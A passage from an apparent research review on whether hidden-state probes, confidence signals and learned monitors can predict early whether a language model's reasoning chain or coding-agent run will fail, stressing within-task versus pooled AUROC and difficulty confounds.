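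Even at four tokens, the probe captured only part of a problem's difficulty. Scoring each solution by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981 on the same solutions.

### Could a differently trained probe find more?

One objection is that the probe was trained on data pooled across problems, where failures differ from successes mostly in problem difficulty, so it might not use a weaker signal about the attempt.

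Bulut tested this after seeing the main results. For each problem, the average hidden state over all its solutions was subtracted from every individual one:

h′ = h − (average h for the problem)

What remains after centering reflects differences between attempts. A probe trained on these centered states was at chance after four tokens. It peaked at 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) at 32 tokens, then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.47 and 0.54, so the signal at 32 tokens is probably real, but it is small. It would also be hard to use in a live monitor, because centering requires several attempts at the same problem.

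Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, so the signal did not have to work across problems. At four tokens, most of these probes detected no signal, but three had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. Those three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affect an average weighted by failures.

On the first two problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes skipped its reasoning and went straight to an answer. A probe could detect this skipping from the first few tokens, which would explain the result. The result on the third problem is less convincing. Its failed and successful solutions had similar lengths, and the centered probe trained on other problems scored only 0.33 on it. Even with shuffled labels, the best of the 22 scores sometimes reached 0.76.

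On the problems the model nearly always failed, the separate probes found no early difference between the failures and the few successes. Early warning about the attempt itself may therefore work best for unusual failures on problems the model usually solves. That would be useful to an operator, but two or three problems are very little evidence.

### What splitting the data by task controls

Bulut's probe scored 0.849 on problems that were absent from its training data. Splitting the data by task stops a probe from memorizing each task's usual outcome, but it doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation for the score.

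A probe can learn what hard problems have in common and apply it to new ones. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the prompt activations of 60 models. On held-out AMC problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a difficulty score based on human results. For programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, the correlation was 0.81. A probe that predicts difficulty this well on new problems can get a high pooled AUROC however the data are split.

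Subhnil and colleagues compared splitting the data by chain with splitting it by problem, using a probe that predicted correctness from complete chains by Qwen3 models. The AUROC was 0.82 when they split by chain, with 97.6% of validation chains sharing a problem with at least one training chain, and 0.81 when they split by problem. Memorizing problems therefore contributed very little in that experiment. The comparison doesn't show whether the probe relied on difficulty, which was available to it under both splits.

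Controlling for difficulty takes repeated attempts at the same task, and often a lot of them. If the model succeeds with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If a model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. Tasks where every attempt has the same outcome contribute nothing to the within-task AUROC, so a study can collect thousands of attempts and still have few useful comparisons.

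### Other models and a counterexample

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop in four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question and trained probes on the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps, so the result isn't limited to the first few tokens. Averaged over the models, AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within questions on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task about ordering three objects.

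The one clear exception was the Llama-8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them. For the same model, the probe scored 0.51 within questions on both other datasets, so reasoning training alone doesn't explain the exception.

He and colleagues also trained probes directly on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question, which improved the within-question ranking. But they matched the solutions by the fraction of steps completed, which a live monitor can't calculate until the solution ends.

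The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs every token through the same layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that had stated a conclusion by then. In 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%).

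Difficulty can't explain that result, but timing explains much of it. On a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer was the first to state its conclusion, and only 52% of the time otherwise. It seems to have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, much like in the short failures on two of Bulut's problems. That is information about the attempt, but the activations may not be needed to get it, since a simple word-based classifier was right on 75% of the 73 pairs after reading the same 48 tokens.

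The signal also hasn't been shown to carry over to other settings. The probe was right on 53% of pairs from GSM8K and, for another model in the same family, on 57% of pairs from the logic questions. Both intervals include chance.

### Adding a probe to a difficulty baseline

With only one attempt per task, researchers can still test whether a probe adds anything to a predictor that uses facts about the question. In the logic experiment, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, the gain shrank to 0.053, and its interval included zero.

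Bulut ran a preregistered test of this kind on Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, fixing the outcome, the inputs and the criterion for success before looking at the test results. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was attempting it. The early signals were 15 summary statistics from the first 512 tokens, including the model's average uncertainty about the next token and how much its hidden state changed from one token to the next.

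On held-out problems, adding the early signals raised the AUROC for predicting the final outcome from 0.828 to 0.853. The gain of 0.026 has an interval from −0.054 to +0.167, so the signals could make predictions slightly worse or much better. The test had only 33 runs, and the baseline already ranked all 16 Gemma-4 runs perfectly, so only the 17 Ministral-3 runs could show a gain. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The test also used summaries of the hidden states rather than the full vectors, so it is much weaker evidence against probes than the within-task comparison.

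### The limit set by chance

A low within-task score doesn't necessarily mean the probe is flawed. An attempt's continuation value is its chance of still succeeding. If that value is 0.5, no one can tell from the prefix whether the attempt will succeed. As Subhnil and colleagues point out, the prefix fully determines the hidden states, so a probe can't predict the outcome better than an ideal reader of the prefix could.

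The best AUROC a probe could reach among attempts at the same task depends on how far their continuation values have diverged. Suppose that at some point half of 100 attempts have a continuation value of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. The first group will produce about 35 successes and 15 failures, and the second about 15 successes and 35 failures. If a probe recovered every continuation value exactly, it would rank the success above the failure in 1,225 of the 2,500 success-failure pairs, rank it below in 225, and tie in 1,050, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If the values were 0.55 and 0.45, the best possible AUROC would be 0.55.

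Bulut's probe scores 0.556 at 32 tokens. It may be missing most of the available information, or it may be capturing nearly all of it because the attempts have barely diverged by then. Measuring the continuation values at the same positions would show which explanation is right, but Bulut reused existing solutions and didn't sample new continuations from them.

Other experiments provide good evidence that many chains can still either succeed or fail long after they begin. Bulut sampled continuations from prefixes of chains by Gemma-4 and Ministral-3, then sampled four more from each of the 148 prefixes where one to three of the first four had succeeded. Of these prefixes, 55 had three to five successes out of eight. Each continuation was limited to about 1,500 tokens, so some may have failed only because they reached the limit.

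Bulut used the same chains for a restart control, which compares continuing from a prefix with starting over on the same total number of tokens. On problems that a fresh start of 4,096 tokens couldn't reliably solve, Bulut looked for prefixes from which the model succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat a fresh start by at least 50 percentage points. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had such a prefix. For Ministral-3's long chains, continuing still beat restarting in all nine cases where the token counts matched exactly, but a longer restart also reached the 75% mark in 11 of 13 cases. Existing reasoning thus seems to save tokens more often than it makes an otherwise unreachable solution possible.

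Subhnil and colleagues' breakdown of failures helps to explain why difficulty dominates. They sampled continuations at points along Qwen3-4B's failed chains on hard mathematics problems to estimate the chance of success at each point. In a set of 22,877 such chains, 55% never had an estimated chance above 10%, even before the first step. Another 39% started above 10% but later fell below it, and the remaining 5% stayed above it at every point the researchers checked.

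In the first group, the problem itself is enough to explain the failure, and a good predictor could flag it without seeing the run. In the second group, the median chain lost its chance of success about 70% of the way through. An early probe can't reliably predict a mistake that the model may or may not make later. These shares depend on the researchers' choice of hard problems, and an easier set would probably have fewer failures of the first kind.

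### What the within-task tests leave open

Bulut's result is strong evidence about the first few tokens but much weaker evidence about probes in general. The within-task test covers one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and stops at 512 tokens, although the model could write up to 32,000. It used only the last layer and four tokens at a time. Bulut also computed the hidden states with a quantized copy of the model, which stores its weights at lower precision. The copy's most likely next token matched the saved text 91% of the time, so its hidden states may differ somewhat from those of the model that wrote the solutions.

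Results could be quite different at later positions. Zhou and colleagues found that, in token-level certainty, information about the question's difficulty appears early, while the weaker information about whether a particular answer is right is mostly near the end. The same may be true of activations.

The most important untested case is probing at an intermediate answer. Zhang and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.8 on mathematics by probing right after the model had written one, when there is a specific answer to judge. Bulut predicts that these scores will also shrink considerably in a within-problem evaluation, but has not tested this. The test might not require new attempts, since a single chain often contains both wrong and right intermediate answers to the same problem. It would have to account for their order, because a model that corrects itself writes the wrong answer first, and a probe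 could score well just by detecting how far along the chain is.

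## Can a monitor tell good and bad runs of the same agent task apart?

On coding tasks, a monitor given only the first few turns can barely tell successful and failed runs of the same task apart. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared such runs by the same model, using hidden-state probes, behavior-based predictors and published monitors. Early in the run, nearly all of these methods had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores were usually higher later in the run and for weaker models. The low early scores make it hard to interpret the high ones that Ruan and colleagues got early in runs by small agents, which are pooled over many tasks.

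### Collections of repeated runs

A within-task comparison needs mixed tasks, which are tasks that the same model has both succeeded and failed at. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took them from three public collections of agent runs and from the coding runs that Silva and colleagues recorded. The table counts a task once for each model that had mixed results on it.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Mixed tasks |
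|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software problems) | three Llama-3 models, 8B to 405B | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench (software problems) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | Laguna-XS.2 | about 5,000 | 500 | 203 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 5,000 | 500 | 174 |

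A large collection of runs can still contain few pairs of a failed and a successful run on the same task. LiveClawBench has 500 tasks with mixed outcomes but only 1,000 such pairs, or two per task. The SWE-agent runs contain 220,055 pairs.

As with reasoning chains, information about the task alone was enough for a high pooled AUROC. On LiveClawBench, a predictor given only a task's domain and official difficulty tier scored 0.826, while predictors that used the beginning of the run scored 0.73 to 0.75.

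### What the probes found in coding agents

Only the SWE-Bench Verified runs were suitable for testing hidden states, because both models are open and Silva and colleagues had saved the exact tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed these tokens back through the models, cutting each run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. At each cut, they trained linear probes to predict the run's outcome from the hidden state of the last token the model had written, taken at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. To save memory, they left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced Laguna-XS.2's mixed tasks from 203 to 142.

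The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one probe, which read Qwen3.6's hidden states and scored 0.551, was significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of tests.

In control tests, the probe scored 1.000 when the researchers gave it a feature that encoded the outcome, and stayed near 0.5 when they gave it random noise or shuffled the labels. This rules out a broken pipeline, but a feature that contains the answer is very easy to use. Adding a weak artificial signal to real hidden states would have been a better test of whether the probe could miss a weak signal.

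The number of mixed tasks also limits how weak a signal the test can detect. For Laguna-XS.2, the standard error was 0.0193. A standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.80 standard errors from chance, so the smallest AUROC it can reliably detect is

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more for these probes on Laguna-XS.2's runs, but a score of 0.53 remains possible.

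Even in the pooled comparison, a baseline with three inputs (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe on Laguna-XS.2's runs at every cut. Its AUROC was higher by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Within tasks, the baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503. All runs cut after the same turn have the same turn count, so the baseline must have relied on the number of tokens. After one turn, many of those tokens belong to the task description, so the baseline may have mostly reflected the description's length.

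The hidden states also contained a run's length and code repository. The researchers could predict the length from them with an R² of up to 0.98 and identify the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00, where 1 is perfect on both measures. Length and repository help predict failure across tasks, since some repositories have harder problems than others, but neither helps much in comparing two runs of the same task.

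The probe lost to the length baseline even though its input encoded length well. It may have overfitted, since each hidden state has 2,048 numbers and there were only 500 tasks. Because the probe failed to make full use of the length signal, it could also have missed a weak signal about how the run was going. The result is good evidence against a strong, easily readable early signal, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain no information about the run's progress. The test covered only single tokens, linear probes and the first ten turns of runs that typically last much longer.

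### When the signal appears

The evidence on later turns comes from predictors that use behavioral features such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools the agent has called. On the SWE-agent collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. Short runs dropping out can't explain the rise, because the group of runs stayed the same. Among the runs that reached turn 20, the AUROC was 0.653.

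Early scores stayed low even when the researchers trained a predictor directly on pairs of runs from the same task, so training on the wrong comparison doesn't explain them. This predictor scored 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five.

On SWE-rebench, seeing more turns did not help the monitor tell good and bad runs of the same task apart. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Using the same eight features on the SWE-agent runs changed their scores by at most 0.035, so the choice of features is not the main reason the results differ between the two sets of runs.

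Published monitors had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, which represents a run as a path through a set of abstract states. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting outcomes early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.45 to 0.52 over the first five steps and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run.

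Signals from the model's output can also arrive late. *Last Step Matters* reports that the confidence agents stated at their final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. That score compares runs of different tasks, and a signal at the final step comes too late to save much.

### Stronger agents fail less predictably

On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict in stronger models. Across the 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.662 (p = 0.0038). The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

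Individual scores are imprecise because each model has only about 29 mixed tasks on average. Random guessing on that many tasks would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the two strongest models' scores are both consistent with chance. The trend is more reliable than any single score, and it also appears in the much larger SWE-agent collection, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

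The researchers treat this as a correlation because the models differ in more than capability. One plausible explanation is that weak agents often fail visibly, for example by repeating a command or producing an invalid action. A strong agent's failed run may look competent until a test rejects its solution. If so, early monitors developed on weak agents will lose accuracy as agents improve.

### How a checkpoint can leak the outcome

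Automata's original evaluation placed checkpoints at fractions of the finished run. As with reasoning chains, such checkpoints can reveal the run's final length, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614. Most of the 25% checkpoint's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from information about the run's final length.

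### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

A weak signal could still be useful if stopping a run loses little enough. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picks a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The run uses the same number of tokens and succeeds or fails as it did originally. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the goal is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the tokens run out.

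The simplest policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. A static ranking starts with the tasks that have the highest value of

(another model's success rate at the task) / (average token cost of the task)

Thompson sampling also uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next task. It keeps a probability distribution over each task's success rate. To choose, it draws a random value from each distribution, divides it by the task's average cost, and tries the task with the highest result. If another model solved a task in seven of ten attempts, that task's distribution can start as Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 0.67. Each new success or failure then updates the distribution.

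How tasks were chosen made a large difference. With a budget of 2 million tokens and Qwen3.6's runs, round-robin solved 53.0 tasks on average, Thompson sampling solved 162.0, and the static ranking solved 166.6. A policy that knew each task's true success rate solved 172.9.

Letting Automata stop Laguna-XS.2's runs after five turns did not help. The researchers tuned its threshold on 250 tasks and tested it on the other 250. Stopping runs without choosing tasks did no better than round-robin and solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling alone, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

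The set-up favors task selection in some ways. The policies were given each task's average cost, calculated from the full set of recorded runs, which an operator wouldn't have for a new task. They also used another model's record on the same tasks, which was unusually informative because the two models' success rates correlated at 0.86. On SWE-rebench, Thompson sampling solved fewer tasks when it started from other models' results (46.1) than when it started with no information (52.5).

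An operator with a long list of bugs may be happy to fix the easy ones first, but someone who needs one particular bug fixed can't switch to another task. They can only continue, restart or give up, and this experiment provides little evidence about those choices.

### How accurate an early monitor would have to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs at turn 5 to find how high the AUROC had to be for adding a monitor to task selection to solve more tasks. On Laguna-XS.2's runs, the monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens and 0.84 with 10 million. If its errors were concentrated on the harder tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

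On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and it became useful only at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes to tasks that use few tokens and usually succeed, which leaves few failing runs to stop. With a larger budget, the policy has to move on to harder tasks, where the agent fails more often. The range of 0.84 to 0.93 is therefore specific to these runs and budgets, and to a monitor that acts at turn 5 and is compared with good task selection.

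### A monitor that waits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from stopping coding runs. The monitor is a separate language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the problem statement and the agent's last eight steps, but not the agent's activations, and it raises no alarm during the first 20 steps.

The monitor's training also differed. It learned to predict both the final outcome and how many of the initially failing tests the unfinished program already passed. Part of the training used pairs of a successful and a failed run at the same task, matched by how far each run had progressed. These pairs train the monitor to use signals other than task difficulty.

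Wang and colleagues set the alarm so that it would wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens, depending on which of four models was acting. The largest saving was with Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. With the alarm, that model kept about 95% of its successes and used 79.6% of the tokens, which is about 19% more successes per token.

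This result is compatible with the replay experiment, in which a weaker monitor had to decide at turn 5, and it shows that stopping runs can be worthwhile with capable agents if the monitor waits. It is less clear how much the monitor detects about the individual run, because Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC. Their full monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures at the 5% setting. A version without the recent steps, which still had the problem statement and the run's progress, caught 22.8%, so much of the performance may come from the task and the length of the run.

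### Why small agents look more predictable

The early-abort results on small agents seem to conflict with the near-chance scores on coding agents. The two sets of experiments differ in almost everything except the type of probe:

| | Small agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Environment | crafting game and simulated shop | real software problems |
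| Length of a run | at most 20 or 10 rounds | median of 55 or 39 steps |
| Attempts per task | 8 or 4 | 10 |
| Layer | one, chosen for each model | four, spread over the model |
| Metric | pooled AUROC | within-task AUROC |
| Score after the first turn | up to 0.86 | close to 0.5 |

The metric could explain a large part of the gap. Ruan and colleagues' TextCraft data has eight runs of each of 100 tasks, so at most 1% of the pairs are two runs of the same task. In WebShop, with four runs of each of 200 tasks, the limit is 0.5%. A probe could guess at random on every same-task pair and still get almost the same pooled score.

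But the metric can't explain the whole gap. On Laguna-XS.2's runs, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher than its within-task AUROC, which puts the pooled figure at about 0.62, still far below 0.86. Outcomes in the small-agent experiments must also be easier to predict for some other reason. For example, the difficulty of a crafting task may be easier to judge from its description, or individual runs may show clearer signs of trouble.

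Run length could produce such signs. More than a third of the small-agent runs end within two rounds, so an early forecast may be made shortly before the outcome. In a 55-step coding run, the first turn covers less than 2% of the run and the first ten cover 18%. Since the signal in the SWE-agent runs grew over the first ten turns, a shorter run might reach the same point after one or two turns.

The weakest agents in LiveClawBench were also the most predictable, which supports the same conclusion. Small models also make basic errors that a probe could detect at once. Ruan and colleagues had to give Llama-3.2-3B special formatting instructions in WebShop to reduce its invalid actions, and they say their results don't separate following the format from understanding the task. Such an error can occur in one run and not in the next, so detecting it would provide information about the particular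 run. On two of Bulut's mathematics problems, the early signal likewise seems to have come from attempts that went straight to an answer without reasoning.

Ruan and colleagues ran every task several times, so they could calculate within-task AUROC from their existing scores to show how much of the signal is about the run rather than the task. If half of the 100 TextCraft tasks have mixed results, the comparison could reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.63, depending on how evenly the outcomes are split. That is precise enough to distinguish an AUROC near 0.8 from one near chance.

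Stopping runs early saves tokens whichever explanation is right. But if the probe mainly detects hard tasks, the successful runs it stops will mostly be the rare successes at those tasks. Restarting wouldn't help much, because the probe would tend to stop the next attempt too. A cascade that keeps 90% of all successes could then make some tasks almost impossible to complete.

### Newer tests on small agents

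In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) probed three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on short Bash, SQL and Python tasks. A probe on the averaged hidden states from the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. They used greedy decoding and one run per task, so their data can't show whether the probe can tell good and bad runs of the same task apart. The probe also read the whole run, so the result doesn't show how early it could give a warning.

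Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, compared runs of the same task for a small agent, but used the agent's stated confidence instead of its activations. Qwen2.5-7B played ALFWorld and, with each action, rated its chance of success from 0 to 100. Over the first three steps, the pooled AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.825 between tasks, using the average confidence for each task, and 0.606 within tasks. The within-task interval was wide, from 0.515 to 0.696, because only 20 tasks had both successful and failed runs.

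Hathidara then trained the agent to give better forecasts, using a reward based on the Brier score. On average, this reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of success. Four versions of the training raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps to between 0.737 and 0.790, but none significantly improved the within-task AUROC. The trained agent recognised difficult tasks sooner, with a pooled AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 at the first step, up from 0.56, but its within-task AUROC at that step was still consistent with chance.

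The result was different in TextWorld, another text game, where Hathidara tested one version of the training. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so the first-step gain must come from differences in the first action the agent chose.

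The ALFWorld score of 0.606 is slightly higher than the early scores on coding tasks, which fits the idea that weaker agents and shorter tasks are easier to monitor. It is far below the pooled 0.815 that Ruan and colleagues' probe reached with a model of the same size in the same environment. Hidden states may contain more information about the run than the agent's stated confidence, but showing this would require testing the probe within tasks.

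## Do hidden activations reveal more than the model's output does?

Probes usually predict failure better than a model's token probabilities or stated confidence do. Their advantage over stronger methods, such as a language model trained to read the same text, is often small or absent. It is also hard to predict failure better than by checking whether several finished attempts agree.

The text so far and the model's weights determine the activations, so anyone who has both could reproduce them. But someone who reads only the text doesn't know what information this particular model's weights contain, and some information may be easier to extract from activations than from words.

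### The rival signals and their costs

| Signal | Extra computation | Needs labeled attempts? | Available mid-attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length so far | none | only to set a threshold | yes |
| Token probability or entropy | almost none | only to set a threshold | yes |
| Text classifier | one pass of a smaller model | yes | yes |
| Stated confidence | a short query | no | yes |
| True-or-false self-check | a short query | no | once there is an answer |
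| Agreement among k samples | k − 1 more attempts | no | no |
| Second model as judge | a pass over the transcript | not if it is only prompted | yes |
| Probe | almost none | yes | yes |

Answer length helps predict errors because hard problems tend to produce long answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on 500 MATH problems, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. These scores use the length of the finished answer, which a live monitor doesn't have. Other signals can predict errors only because they track length. Counting words like "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH, but 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

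Token probability usually means the average log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote:

(1/n) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens and x_t is the token at position t. Entropy at one position is

−Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v the model could have written next. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token. Both measures can mislead in a reasoning model, which may settle on an answer during its chain and then write it with high probability whether or not it is right.

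Many models state nearly the same confidence every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave the top rating 97.7% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.55. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in 14 of 16 tests, reasoning models' ratings were more closely related to whether the model would commit to its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right. In the self-check, called P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". Studies disagree about which of these signals is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best signal can change with how researchers measure confidence, even when the answers stay the same.

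Agreement between a model's answers doesn't reveal an error when the model keeps making the same mistake, and reasoning makes this more common. Althoubi compared pairs of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B gave to the same MATH problem. The two answers matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% of the time with it on.

A second model can also read the transcript, as a prompted judge or as a reward model, which developers train to score answers. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, timed an 8-billion-parameter reward model on answers of up to 24,000 tokens. It took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.025 seconds for a detector that reused the model's own activations. Any monitor that reads only text has less evidence when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning.

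### The looped-model study

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin compared a probe with several readers of the same text. The answers come from the logic experiment with Ouro-RLTT described earlier, in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

Kirin's earlier tests cut each response at the line where the model gives its final answer. An audit of 1,557 responses found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might only have been checking an answer the model had already stated. The 48-token test reduces this problem by using the longest cutoff at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated a conclusion. This choice didn't depend on which responses were correct.

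The probe averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the 48 tokens, at three layers on each of the four loops. This gave 24,576 numbers (3 × 4 × 2,048), which Kirin compressed before fitting a logistic regression. The held-out test had 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. A baseline using only the average and lowest token log-probabilities reached 0.515. Every prefix has 48 tokens, so length can't help with prediction. A word-frequency classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641, which is 0.118 below the probe (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206).

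Word counts ignore most of what a text means, so Kirin also fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict correctness from the same text. DeBERTa is designed to analyse text rather than write it. The second set in the table has 1,164 new questions that need longer proofs.

| Predictor | First set | First set, relabeled | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.530 |
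| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| DeBERTa, reading the text | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.701 |
| Probe | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.683 |

DeBERTa did about as well as the probe on both sets, so Kirin concludes that, across questions, probing the hidden states doesn't outperform every model that reads the visible text. On the first set, though, this result depends on which answer is graded. The model sometimes gives more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose slightly. The change affected only 77 of 1,745 labels, but it left the test with just 29 wrong answers. The second set, which was also graded on the first final answer, had 59 wrong answers and is somewhat better evidence that DeBERTa and the probe perform similarly.

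DeBERTa also did almost as well as the probe at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. It ranked the right answer higher in 72% of the second set's held-out pairs, compared with 74% for the probe. The difficulty baseline from the earlier comparison, which used token probabilities and six facts about the question, scored 0.681 across questions on the second set, almost the same as the probe. One of those facts was which option is correct, so an operator couldn't use this baseline on a new question.

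### Tests on ordinary models

The claim that activations hold more information than the output goes back at least to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that information about truthfulness was concentrated in particular tokens, and that in some cases a model encoded the right answer but wrote a wrong one.

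Yuan and colleagues report one of the largest advantages for a probe. On 200 MATH problems, they compared signals for finished chains by Qwen2.5-3B:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 |
| True-or-false self-check | 0.721 |
| Token log-probability | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

Qwen2.5-3B rated its wrong answers 4.55 out of 5 on average and its right ones 4.87. But the probe also worked best on this model. It scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on the other four models that Yuan and colleagues tested on held-out problems, and they don't report the competing signals for those models. In the 89-chain test mentioned earlier, the same kind of probe scored only 0.80 on Qwen2.5-3B, so 0.953 is probably too high.

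Ghasemabadi and Niu included stronger methods for comparison. Their detector, Gnosis, has about 5 million parameters and uses the hidden states of the whole answer and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They also tested an ordinary probe, a small neural network that uses a single token's hidden state. The table shows AUROC for finished answers by Qwen3-1.7B.

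| Signal | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The ordinary probe beat entropy on two of the three sets and lost to the reward model on all three. Gnosis beat the reward model throughout, but it didn't always beat a strong judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 0.90 on the trivia answers. On mathematics answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model, Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

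Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any signal can do, because a model sometimes guesses right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, where a guess is right with probability c. If its overall accuracy is a, Althoubi shows that the best possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

The first term covers right answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which no signal can tell from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, so K is 0.18 and the limit is 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605 on those questions, which is a better result than it would be if the limit were 1.

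### How the advantage depends on the rival

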